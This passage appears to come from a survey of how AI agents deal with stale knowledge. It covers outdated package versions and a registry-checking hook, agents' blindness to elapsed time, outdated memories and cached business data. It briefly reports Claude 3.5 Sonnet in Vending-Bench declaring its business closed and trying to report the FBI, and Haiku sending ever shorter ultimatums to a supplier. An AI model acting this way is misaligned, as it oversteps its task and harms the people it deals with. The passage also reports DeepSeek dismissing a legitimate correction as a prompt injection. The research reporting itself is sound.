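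4. YUL blocks the write. Its message tells the agent to use NumPy 2.5.4, to allow pandas versions from 3.0.6 up to but not including 4.0.0, and to replace numpyfast with a real package.
5. The agent tries again with a corrected manifest, which YUL also checks.
6. Once every dependency passes, YUL lets the write go through.

YUL accepts an open-ended range such as "pandas 2 or later" because the range includes the latest release, although the package manager may still install an older one. It also blocks install commands that name an old version. Rejecting nonexistent packages is useful because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under it.

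Designers of such a hook must also decide what it does when it can't reach the registry. In the July version, CHAINS let the write through so that a network failure would never stop the agent, but this means some stale versions will get past the hook.

With YUL running, Opus tried to write a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek tried to write a stale version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 of them (96%).

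In DeepSeek's two failures, both with GitHub Actions, it treated the correction as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Its reasoning in one run included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist". The suggested releases were newer than DeepSeek's training data, so this resembles Gemini's refusal to accept the year. YUL also identified the releases by long strings of letters and digits, which the model couldn't confirm from memory. DeepSeek flagged the correction as a possible injection in 11 runs altogether, and in some of them it checked the suggestion against an official source and accepted it.

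Opus never voiced this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues point out that Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user. OpenCode presents the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, so DeepSeek had no way to tell who had written it. This explanation is plausible, but the two harnesses ran different models, so the difference could also come from the models themselves.

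Two of Opus's three failures were in Cargo projects, where it listed old versions in a Windows-only manifest section that YUL did not read. In the third, a Maven project, Opus deliberately kept an old version for compatibility.

Opus may have been right to keep it. The researchers counted any run that ended on the latest release as corrected, even if the project needed an older one. Without YUL, for example, both agents kept an old Go package because later releases required a newer version of Go than the machine had, but with YUL, every stale Go run ended on the latest release. The 93% and 96% therefore measure how often the agents complied with YUL, not how many of its blocks were unnecessary.

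### Why the cutoff is only part of the explanation

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models choose package versions that were already old at the models' knowledge cutoff, so releases after the cutoff are not the only reason the choices are out of date. They built a benchmark called PinTrace from 1,000 Stack Overflow questions and had ten models answer them in Python, without tools for looking anything up. In the main test, they asked each model to write a version number next to each package it used.

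Each model's median version dated from 9 to 31 months before its cutoff. Both extremes are uncertain because the researchers got those models' cutoffs by asking the models. GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, had a lag of about 16 months. Qwen3.5's median version dated from June 2023, which is old for a model released in February 2026, whatever its cutoff.

This is likely because older versions, like older news, appear more often in the training text. The models also tended to choose the same few versions. Requests, a package for fetching web pages, has more than 50 releases, but 75% of the version numbers the models gave for it were 2.31.0.

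This lag adds to the time since the cutoff. A year after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 would typically suggest a version about 28 months old. An agent that counted only the 12 months since the cutoff would underestimate p, the chance that a newer version exists.

Depending on the model, between 37% and 56% of the tasks included at least one package version with a known security flaw. Most of these versions had flaws rated high or critical. For each model, between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before its training cutoff, so in principle it could have learned about them. A later cutoff would not fix this if the model still favoured the versions it had seen most often.

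The share of tasks with flaws is probably higher than in ordinary programming, because Wang, Wu and colleagues used only packages with at least one recorded flaw. When a model gave no version, they assumed the latest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known flaws. The most common flawed version in their results, Django 6.0.1, came out after nearly every model's cutoff, so most of its 400 appearances probably come from this assumption. The assumption can't explain much of GPT-5.4's result, in which 46% of tasks included a known flaw, because that model gave a version for 95% of the packages it used.

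Old versions can also stop code from running. Many old Python packages need a component that Python 3.12 removed. On a second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check for errors under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12.

The rate of flawed choices is much lower in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people proposed for popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known flaw 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. These rates are per package instead of per task, and cover many packages with no recorded flaws. The agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that agents are more careless.

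In 87% of the agents' flawed choices, a fixed version was already available, so a lookup could have prevented the problem. Repairing it afterwards can take more work. In 37% of the agents' cases, compared with 13% of people's, the project would have had to move to a new major version, which may require changes to the code.

### Telling the model and supplying the answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues also told models to avoid versions with known flaws. The share of tasks with a flaw fell only from 46% to 44% for GPT-5.4, and rose from 51% to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then gave the models a list of recommended package versions, choosing the newest release without a known flaw where there was one. The share fell to 11% for GPT-5.4 and 15% for Sonnet, and was at most 28% for the other models. Some flaws remained because about 9% of the packages had no release without a known flaw, and because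 the models used packages that were not on the list.

On the second set of tasks, supplying versions also raised the share of Sonnet's programs that passed their tests from 7% to 46%, mainly because more of them could be installed. GPT-5.4's pass rate started at 49% and fell slightly.

A safety instruction gives a model a goal but not the information it needs to meet it. It might work better for an agent with tools, which could look up the flaws. The PinTrace models couldn't do this, so the result doesn't show that instructions are useless in general.

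The type of instruction may matter too. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, suggests in its *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* telling coding assistants to "prefer the latest stable release". Sharma and colleagues call this weak, because a prompt can't make a model comply. The guide also suggests telling assistants to use the official package manager. That should help more, since the install command looks up the latest release even if the model fails to account for its knowledge being old. It doesn't help with GitHub Actions, which has no install command, so a hook or a supplied list is more useful there.

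### Why the newest version is not always best

A new version can break a working project without producing an error. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chatbot plugin that used lodash, a JavaScript package, to pick three random items from a list. After an update from version 3.10.1 to 4.17.21, the same instruction still ran without an error but returned only one item. Agents can also misunderstand what changed. In *Update from Hell* (2026), a new version of a database package reported an error when a whole number became too large, a change explained in its upgrade guide. Some agents' repairs failed the test because they kept the old behaviour.

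Sometimes a project can't use the newest version. In one of the YUL tasks, a project written in Kotlin had to run on Java 7, a very old version of Java, so both agents usually chose an old Kotlin release. DeepSeek found a suitable one by trying successively older releases, which is a much better way to choose an old version than remembering one from training.

A new release can also be malicious. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account in September 2025 and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Developers download these packages a combined 2 billion-plus times a week. npm removed the harmful versions after about two hours. Before then, an ordinary install command could have fetched one, and a hook that required the latest release would have blocked the safe versions and recommended the harmful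 ones.

Some teams therefore wait before adopting a new release, a practice called a cooldown. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks of this kind and found that eight had a window of less than a week. GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that Dependabot would wait three days before proposing a new release. Security fixes are exempt because waiting would leave a known flaw in place.

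Nobody has established the best length for a cooldown. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted one before it became the default. Seven days was the most common general delay, but they note that this shows what early adopters preferred rather than what works best. A few projects made exceptions, such as for cryptographic packages that needed fixes quickly.

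*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that teams that use cooldowns rely on others to discover attacks. If everyone waited and only users found attacks, the delay would achieve nothing. But GitHub says that maintainers, security researchers and automatic scanners also examine new releases, which they can do while ordinary users wait. It concedes that a short delay does little against harmful code that stays inactive for months.

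A better target than "latest" would be the newest release that works with the rest of the project, has no known serious flaw and has been public for a few days. A release that fixes a serious flaw should be exempt from the wait. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark with similar criteria. It would score agents on whether they avoid versions with flaws known at the time and follow the project's own rules, and would penalise them for adding unnecessary packages.

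A hook could enforce much of this. It could block packages that don't exist and versions with known serious flaws, but only warn about a version that is merely old. The agent could keep the old version if it gave a reason, such as the need to run on Java 7, which a developer could review. This would reduce needless blocks, but the hook would need a current vulnerability database as well as the registry. Regular updates would still make sense because the hook would miss flaws that nobody has reported yet, some of which the latest release may already have fixed.

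These conditions will sometimes conflict. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that for 95% of the flawed versions in their study, every release with the same major version number also had a known flaw. Avoiding known flaws would mean replacing the package or moving to another major version, which is more likely to break the project. If no release meets every condition, the agent should explain the choice to the developer before it installs anything.

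## Whether agents notice how much time has passed since they last looked

Looking up a fact fixes the problem of old training data only for a while. A version number that an agent fetched on Monday may be out of date by Friday, and a price or a hotel vacancy can change within minutes. In a long conversation, the agent has to decide whether to rely on what it read earlier or look again, based partly on how long ago it looked.

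*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model observes tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, but not elapsed time. When a user replies, the harness adds the reply to the end of the conversation, and the text is the same whether the user took three seconds or three months. The harness can supply the time by putting a timestamp on each message or by offering a clock as a tool. The model then has to work out how old a fact in the conversation is and judge how fast facts of that kind change.

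### TicToc: comparing models with people

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues introduced a test called TicToc in *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (October 2025). It measures whether models make this judgement as people do. In July 2026 they published a larger version, with 76 scenarios at three levels of time sensitivity, in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*.

| How fast things change | Scenarios | Example | Average gaps before the last message |
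|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 29 | An airline's baggage rules | 3 minutes, 3 days, 3 months |
| Moderately | 25 | Hotel rooms and rates | 3 minutes, 3 hours, 3 days |
| Fast | 22 | Share prices | 3 seconds, 3 minutes, 3 hours |

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote candidate conversations for each scenario. GPT-4.1 and then the researchers removed the faulty ones, leaving 1,864. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up or tried to do something, and the user then sends a message that the earlier result might answer. For example, a booking fails because no places are left, and the user later asks for the same booking again. Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in when this last message arrives.

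Students and paid online workers read each version and voted on whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool, or said they were unsure but leaned one way. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who repeatedly chose a tool call after a short gap but not after a long one. They averaged the votes on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call a tool) and kept the 3,016 of 5,592 samples that showed a clear preference. The paper's main text swaps the cut-off scores for the two classes, but its appendix on training confirms the direction of the scale given here.

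The researchers scored each model by its normalized alignment rate:

½ × (share of samples where people wanted a tool call and the model made one + share where people wanted a direct answer and the model gave one)

Suppose a model calls a tool in 70% of the cases where people want a call and answers directly in 60% of the cases where they don't. Its normalized rate is the average of the two, 65%. Averaging is necessary because the voters usually wanted a call. In the first, smaller version of TicToc, they preferred a call in 1,147 samples and a direct answer in only 232. An agent that always called a tool would have matched 83% of those preferences, but its normalized rate would have been 50%, the same as would be expected from choosing at random.

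### What the models did with timestamps

The 18 models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral families. Newer models have since superseded all of them. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. No model could be expected to score much higher, because the three versions of each conversation were then identical and a model could judge only by the subject, for instance by assuming that a share price goes out of date sooner than a fact about a planet.

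With timestamps, the OpenAI models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models made more tool calls both where people wanted them and where they didn't, whereas using the timestamps as people do would have reduced calls in the second case. By habit, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B called a tool almost every time, while the OpenAI and Qwen models usually answered directly.

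Difficulty subtracting timestamps can't explain much of this. When Cheng and colleagues had the harness state the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better, and the rest gained at most four percentage points.

The models may have judged a conversation's age by its number of turns. They called tools more often as the number of turns grew, with or without timestamps, even when the researchers compared only conversations with similar time gaps. Another possible reason is that longer conversations contain more earlier tool calls for a model to imitate. But agents in a different test also handled turns better than time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that negotiating agents closed nearly every deal when they had a limited number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better with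 repeated updates on how much time was left.

Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, so Cheng and colleagues could check whether it mentioned time. Across six model sizes, only 1% to 3% of the reasoning traces cited a timestamp, and 9% to 16% contained any time-related word. Turning reasoning on barely changed the scores. Some small models also didn't follow their own conclusions. In a quarter of its traces, the 1.7-billion-parameter model decided to answer directly but then called a tool, and these cases made up 61% of its unwanted calls. This happened in at most 2% of traces from the three largest models.

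A low score on TicToc doesn't always mean poor judgement. The voters bore no consequences from the calls or the mistakes, and the score treats a missed call and a needless one as equally bad, though they seldom are before a commitment. If a lookup costs one cent and always reveals a change, it is worth making before a possible $20 mistake whenever the chance of a change is above 0.05%. An agent that looked everything up would score 50%, but could still be right to do so. Needless calls can do more harm in the scenarios where tools also change things. In some of these, the user repeats a request that has already succeeded, so an agent that calls the tool again might make a second booking.

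### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published TicToc results for models released in 2026, but several studies test related skills. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents respond when a user returns to a conversation after a planned event. In its main example, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the agent's notes include instructions to fast beforehand and bring certain documents. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The notes don't record whether the user went to the appointment, but its date has passed, so the agent should drop the preparations and suggest something suitable for the evening, such as rest, or ask which event the user has in mind.

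The researchers tried 14 kinds of appointment on five models, with a clock available as a tool. The four models that show their reasoning checked the clock in 157 of the 168 conversations where the user's request gave no date. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, almost never checked it. But in 42 of the 92 answers that followed a clock check after the appointment date, the model still treated the appointment as upcoming. The researchers also examined 346 reasoning traces from conversations after the date, including some where the harness had supplied the time. In almost all of them the model noted that the date had passed, but in 116 it noted this and still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

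The test material probably makes this error more common than it would be elsewhere. The notes included the user's earlier plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparing the next day, which seems to fit a question about tonight in any month. Some models repeated the plan almost word for word. A longer absence didn't help the models notice the problem. When the harness ran the clock tool for the model, out-of-date answers rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

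Not all recent models make this error. After checking the clock, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated the past appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 answers, while its successor, V4.1 Flash, did so in none of 21. But newer versions don't always do better. *ContractBench* (2026) reports results for 38 model variants on 33 tasks where agents must stop using expired tool results and copy other results exactly. Successive GPT versions scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%.

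The strongest agents can estimate elapsed time well if they have timestamps or other time cues. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long they had spent on 23 tasks they had just finished. With the full session record, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. The agents often found clock readings in their own logs. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' typical errors grew to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short question-and-answer tasks.

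Time also passes while a model is thinking. In another AgentTime experiment, researchers asked Fable 5.1 to work on a difficult question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after fifteen. Any price it had read at the start would have been ten minutes old by that first clock check. An agent that checks a fact and then reasons at length can therefore create a long check-to-use gap without noticing.

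### Acting on goods that have not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early simulation of a small business, shows what can go wrong when an agent misjudges whether something has happened yet. A model runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It orders goods by email and sends instructions to a second program that stocks the machine. The models tested in February 2025 are now outdated, but the mistake is still instructive.

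A supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agents often assumed that the goods had arrived and ordered the machine to be stocked. The delivery might not come until later in the day, in which case the stocking program reported an error. A person could have waited for the delivery email or checked the inventory again later, but the models tended to look for a deeper problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When it found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, it tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Sonnet's average final net worth over five runs was $2,218, the highest of any model, but its worst run ended with $476.

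Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake from Sonnet, which had treated a forecast as something that had already happened. Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods had arrived, and never looked again. Its information was soon out of date, but it kept accusing the supplier of taking its money and sent ever shorter ultimatums, the last of which allowed one second. Checking the inventory again would have exposed either model's error.

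More recent models also try to use stock they don't have, though they can recover more calmly. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., October 2026) had agents run 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days. On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to send products to seven sites while an order was still in transit. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total, but there weren't enough of the products it wanted, and the system rejected all 49 of its requests. Kimi ended the day and waited for the delivery. Its mistake was at least partly to rely on the total rather than check each product, since a fresh total would have been just as misleading as an old one.

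An agent that gets such an error message may still not check next time. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units remained. It corrected itself and sent the three units to one site, but five days later it made the same four impossible requests.

The simulator rejected these requests, so they did little direct damage. The lasting harm came from machines that stood empty or half empty. Four of the five models in AutoVend finished with less money than a simple rule-based program that tracked stock and outstanding orders before buying. Kimi K3 averaged 92,000 yuan and the program 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only model to beat the program, averaged 309,000. Product choice, visit costs and much else contributed to these differences, and Shi and colleagues don't estimate how much of the shortfall came from failed requests.

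### Looking too often

An agent that is unsure whether something has changed can also waste money by checking again and again. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues observe in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* that reloading a page doesn't make concert tickets go on sale sooner. They found that agents tend either to keep refreshing or to give up after a few tries. Their benchmark, which Microsoft released in 2026, has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites where events follow a script. In one task, the agent has to watch a music service's list of trending songs and "like" a song when its lyrics mention a subway.

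The researchers gave each model one of two tools for waiting. With sleep, the model chose how many seconds to pause and then inspected the page again. With wait_for, a small program compared the page's text with a saved copy every second and called the model only when something new appeared. These are the results for GPT-5.4, the best of the three models.

| | sleep | wait_for |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a task lasting up to 10 minutes | $1.17 | $0.23 |
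| Median cost of a task lasting up to 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Tasks completed out of 100, 40-minute version | 56 | 69 |

With sleep, longer waits cost more, and one successful task cost $31.15. The comparison program makes most checks almost free, so the agent can check every second and call the model only when there is something to judge. In the decision rule, this lowers c without lowering s.

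In 20 of the tasks, the event never happened, and the right response was to keep watching until the end. GPT-5.4 with sleep did this in only 70% of cases, while every other combination of model and tool did so in at least 95%. In some of the failed runs, GPT-5.4 reported that it had not found the expected message and stopped, even though there was still time for it to arrive.

In SentinelBench, an agent that looks late can usually still detect the condition it is watching for, because most conditions stay true once met. An agent told to buy a share if its price briefly falls below $500 could miss its chance by looking late. Maldaner and colleagues leave such tasks for later work.

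### Reminders, training and plain code

Cheng and colleagues tried the easiest remedy, adding a sentence to the system prompt that told models the environment might change and that they should be aware of the time elapsed. It had little or no effect. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, a simple freshness cue also did not measurably steer GPT-5.6 models towards checking the stale item.

A longer prompt with worked examples helped more. The examples included a houseplant's soil, which can't dry out in five minutes but will have lost water after four days, and exam grades, which a professor is unlikely to post within seconds but may well post within a week. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini improved substantially, but most other models improved little or not at all. Stronger models may be better at applying such examples to new subjects, in which case current models could benefit more than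 the 2025 results suggest.

Training had a much larger effect. The researchers used direct preference optimization, a method that shows a model a preferred and a rejected response to the same conversation and makes the preferred one more likely. For each response, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become since training began. Training minimises

−log σ(β × (r of preferred response − r of rejected response) − δ), where δ = |S − 1.5|

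σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and S is the average human vote on a scale from 0 to 3. A unanimous vote gives δ = 1.5 and a near tie gives a δ close to 0, so the clearest cases influence training the most.

Five open models with at most 8 billion parameters were trained on 50 of the scenarios, and all of them improved greatly on the other 26, so they must have learned something more general than the right answers for particular scenarios. But the time gaps in the test scenarios came from the same few ranges as those in training, so a model could have improved a good deal by learning which gaps usually require checking again. It would also have learned the voters' typical preferences, which don't reflect how much a particular user stands to lose.

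*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan et al., 2026) gives a model the elapsed time through a separate input instead of in its text. The system converts the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers, which adjust the values passing through the layers of a small Qwen model. Training changes only the parts added to the Qwen model. An attacker can't falsify this input by typing a different time into the conversation.

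The model that received the time through a separate input answered 93% of multiple-choice decisions correctly, such as whether to refresh a saved result. Its accuracy fell to 55% without the time and to 33% when the researchers swapped in times from other questions, so it was clearly using the time. A model with comparable training that received the time as ordinary text scored 99%. The separate input also transferred poorly to questions about when a usage quota resets, with the model getting only 51% of them right when its training left them out.

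Siavoshian and colleagues say ordinary code is more transparent and reliable than a model for simple checks, such as whether a saved result has expired. The health-check study supports this. Putting the current date in the user's request reduced the number of answers that treated a past appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. When the harness also compared the dates and stated that the appointment date had passed, the number fell from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs.

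That is far better than TicToc's models did when the harness gave them the number of minutes elapsed. The likely reason is that "the appointment date has passed" is enough to show that the data is stale, whereas a model given "20 minutes passed" still has to estimate how fast a restaurant queue moves. Code can handle the whole check only when somebody knows how long the fact stays valid.

Comparing dates correctly doesn't show what happened in the meantime. After the harness added a note that the date had passed, 54% of the answers contained wording associated with a completed appointment, though that count includes some cautiously worded answers. The user might have missed the health check or moved it to July, and the agent could find out only by asking.

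## Agents acting on remembered and cached facts that no longer hold

An agent needs a store outside the model to remember a customer's address between sessions. The harness writes to this store and later copies parts of it into the text the model reads. Companies also give agents cached copies of business data, because the original systems are often slow or limit the number of requests.

### How agents store and find memories

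*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compares the main kinds of memory store. The simplest shows the model the transcripts of all its past sessions, which soon becomes expensive. Another keeps a summary that a model rewrites after each session, and a third keeps a table of facts in which a new value replaces the old one. The fourth keeps every passage and searches for the relevant ones when a question arrives. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

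The similarity between a question and a stored fact doesn't show whether the fact is still current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that moved from port 8000 to port 8080. A question about the port matches both records equally well. Similarity scores also can't separate updates from repeats, because changing a number is a smaller edit than rewording a statement. In a small labelled set, statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average similarity to it of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for statements that reworded it.

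The obsolete entry does harm even when the search also finds the new one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 45% for the smaller model and 88% for the larger. Part of the drop may come from the test material, in which the new "facts" are often false. For example, one obsolete statement correctly names Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and its replacement names Thomas Kyd. A model's training would favour the obsolete answer in such cases.

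Memory stores that replace old values avoid much of this problem. Mishra and Mishra tested agents on facts that changed between sessions, such as a refund that a customer had renegotiated. With a search-based store, which kept the old values, success rates ranged from 30% to 95% depending on the model and the type of work. Success rates were 70% to 100% with a fact table and 80% to 100% with a rewritten summary, both of which replaced old values. In the first round of tests, combining the table with search did worse than the table alone because the search brought the old values back.

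### Changes that nobody announces

An agent can easily replace an old value when the user states a new one, but people often mention a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026), a benchmark published in May, contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one untrue without referring to it. Each scenario is placed in a 50-session history of about 150,000 tokens, most of it unrelated. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the later remark concerns something the old fact depends on.

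In the researchers' worked example, a user says they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later they complain that a doctor wants the cast on their leg to stay on for at least six more weeks. Three questions, called probes, then test the agent:

1. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The agent should notice that this has probably changed.
2. The second asks for a new scenic cycling route to work tomorrow, since the user enjoys the ride. The agent should reject the assumption.
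3. In the third, the user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks how best to get there. The question mentions neither the bike nor the cast, so the agent has to remember the cast unasked and suggest something like a taxi.

Another model marked the 1,200 answers for each system. Its marks matched those of human markers on 96% of a sample, and it mostly erred by rejecting acceptable answers. The table averages results across the two kinds of scenario.

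| System | Notices the change | Rejects the old assumption | Acts on the change unasked | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models without a special memory system, though it may have had a slight advantage because the researchers also used it to write the questions. It usually recognized a change when asked about it, but when a request contained an outdated assumption, it went along with it more than three times in four. This is worrying in an agent that acts for people, because a request to send something to "my usual address" assumes that the address is still current, and few users will first ask the agent whether it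 is.

Poor search explains only some of the failures. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems they tested. For the first two probes, its search found the new information 77.5% of the time, but the old entry nearly always ranked first. Earlier, when the new information came in, LightMem had often retrieved the old entry too, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating. In one case, the agent correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, then gave advice for Seattle when a question assumed the user still lived there.

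CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, makes the decision when the new information arrives:

1. It extracts anything that might change what it knows about the user and files it under one of ten areas of life, such as health or transport.
2. It looks for older memories that the news could affect, including in other areas. A leg injury belongs under health but leads it to look at commuting too.
3. A model decides whether each of these memories still holds, has a replacement or is out of date. If the old fact is unsafe but nobody knows the new one, CUPMem marks the current state as unknown.
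4. When a question arrives, CUPMem checks its assumptions against these labels and bases the answer on the memories still marked as active.

Running on GPT-4o mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gain on the second probe. On the third probe, it scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because the question contains no assumption to check and a weak model still has to work out that a cast matters for the journey. CUPMem also relies on a fixed list of topics and cost about $0.37 per scenario, against $0.02 for LightMem.

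Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, so an agent that distrusted all its old memories would do well on the first two probes. The scores therefore don't show how often CUPMem would retire a fact that still holds, which is the memory system's equivalent of a needless block. Some changes are also temporary. The user may be cycling again in two months, and an agent that has permanently retired the fact that they cycle will then be wrong.

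### Memories that rest on other memories

When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the agent's restaurant suggestions and its guesses about the commute go out of date along with the address. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, record these dependencies as links between memories. When new evidence replaces a memory, their program follows the links and labels the old memory "superseded", a claim based on it "needs verification", and a decision based on that claim "historical only".

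On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the next best method made 29. Most of the benefit came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes a replaced fact. Without this step, errors on such questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Following the links helped much less. Without it, total errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway, and links might matter more in a large store. But the benchmark supplied the links, and extracting them from ordinary notes is still an unsolved problem.

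The study also gives a reason not to delete old memories. A method that had a model rewrite them in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps the old text, answered all of them correctly. For example, an agent tracing a parcel from last month needs the address that was right then. The "needs verification" label could also help before an agent commits resources, because it gives the harness a short list of facts to check.

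### Cached business data and refresh schedules

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, September 2026) simulates a company that manages software licences. People join and leave, licences change hands, prices change, and a ledger records every event. An agent answers 180 questions about things like spending and possible savings, mostly from cached copies of the company's data. A program can use the ledger to work out the right answer both when the question is asked and when the system last refreshed the data. A wrong answer counts as a freshness error if it was right at the last refresh, and as a reasoning error otherwise.

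The researchers ran the same 180 questions in four conditions and counted the freshness errors.

| | Cache built 1 day before | Cache built 28 days before |
|---|---|---|
| With scheduled refresh | 7 | 4 |
| Without refresh | 7 | 45 |

After one day, the refreshed and unrefreshed caches produced the same seven errors on the same questions, since a refresh had had almost no time to make a difference. After 28 days, the unrefreshed cache produced about eleven times as many errors as the refreshed one, and 37% of its answers were correct, compared with 65%. The difference between 7 and 4 is too small to be meaningful.

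The schedule gave each type of record its own interval. These are the results for the 28-day cache.

| Type of record | Refresh interval | Age when read, with refresh | Errors with refresh | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 5 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 29 days | 0 | 0 |

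A cache's overall age is misleading because its records have different ages. A cache built four weeks ago held user records that were one day old. An agent that treated everything in it as four weeks old would make many pointless checks, and one that saw that the user records had been refreshed recently might wrongly trust the cached prices.

Even a single record's age isn't enough to judge whether it is stale, because some records hardly ever change. Contract terms were the oldest data in the cache and caused no errors. By the change-rate formula from the first section, a record that changes every ten days on average and is refreshed weekly is out of date about 28% of the time. One that changes once a year and is refreshed monthly is out of date about 4% of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend basing refresh intervals on measured rates of change rather than on how important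 the data seems. They did not measure what each refresh costs, so their results don't show whether refreshing prices daily would be worth it to remove the last four errors.

They also found that an obvious warning sign, the number of times the system read a record past its refresh date, did not show whether scheduled refresh was on. The count was zero either way, because the system refreshed every record in time when the schedule was on and skipped checking whether records were overdue when it was off. A log of when each type of record was last refreshed would have shown the difference.

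ChurnBench used one model and an invented company, so its counts can't be used to estimate how often real agents give stale answers. But the effect of turning refresh off is large enough to trust, and it occurred without any change to the agent's judgement.

### Ignoring a current value and trusting an outdated one

Keeping the store current does not guarantee that the agent will act on the values it retrieves. In Mishra and Mishra's tests with GPT-4.1 mini, the search-based store retrieved the latest value of a changed fact in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on that value in 30 of them. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers' program looked for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and missed some that the agent had reformatted.

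The old value often appeared beside the new one without dates, and the agent averaged the two, asked about them or picked the old one. Asking is reasonable when the next step is to pay a refund. Claude Opus 4.8 was similarly cautious in a separate test where it had full transcripts. It quoted the latest refund amount correctly, but sometimes asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying it, because the only evidence for the increase was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had told it. If only completed tasks are scored, this caution is recorded as a memory failure.

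Models can also trust retrieved text too much. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that courts should defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws. The researchers first asked models each question without any document. For each question a model answered correctly, they then gave it one real but outdated document.

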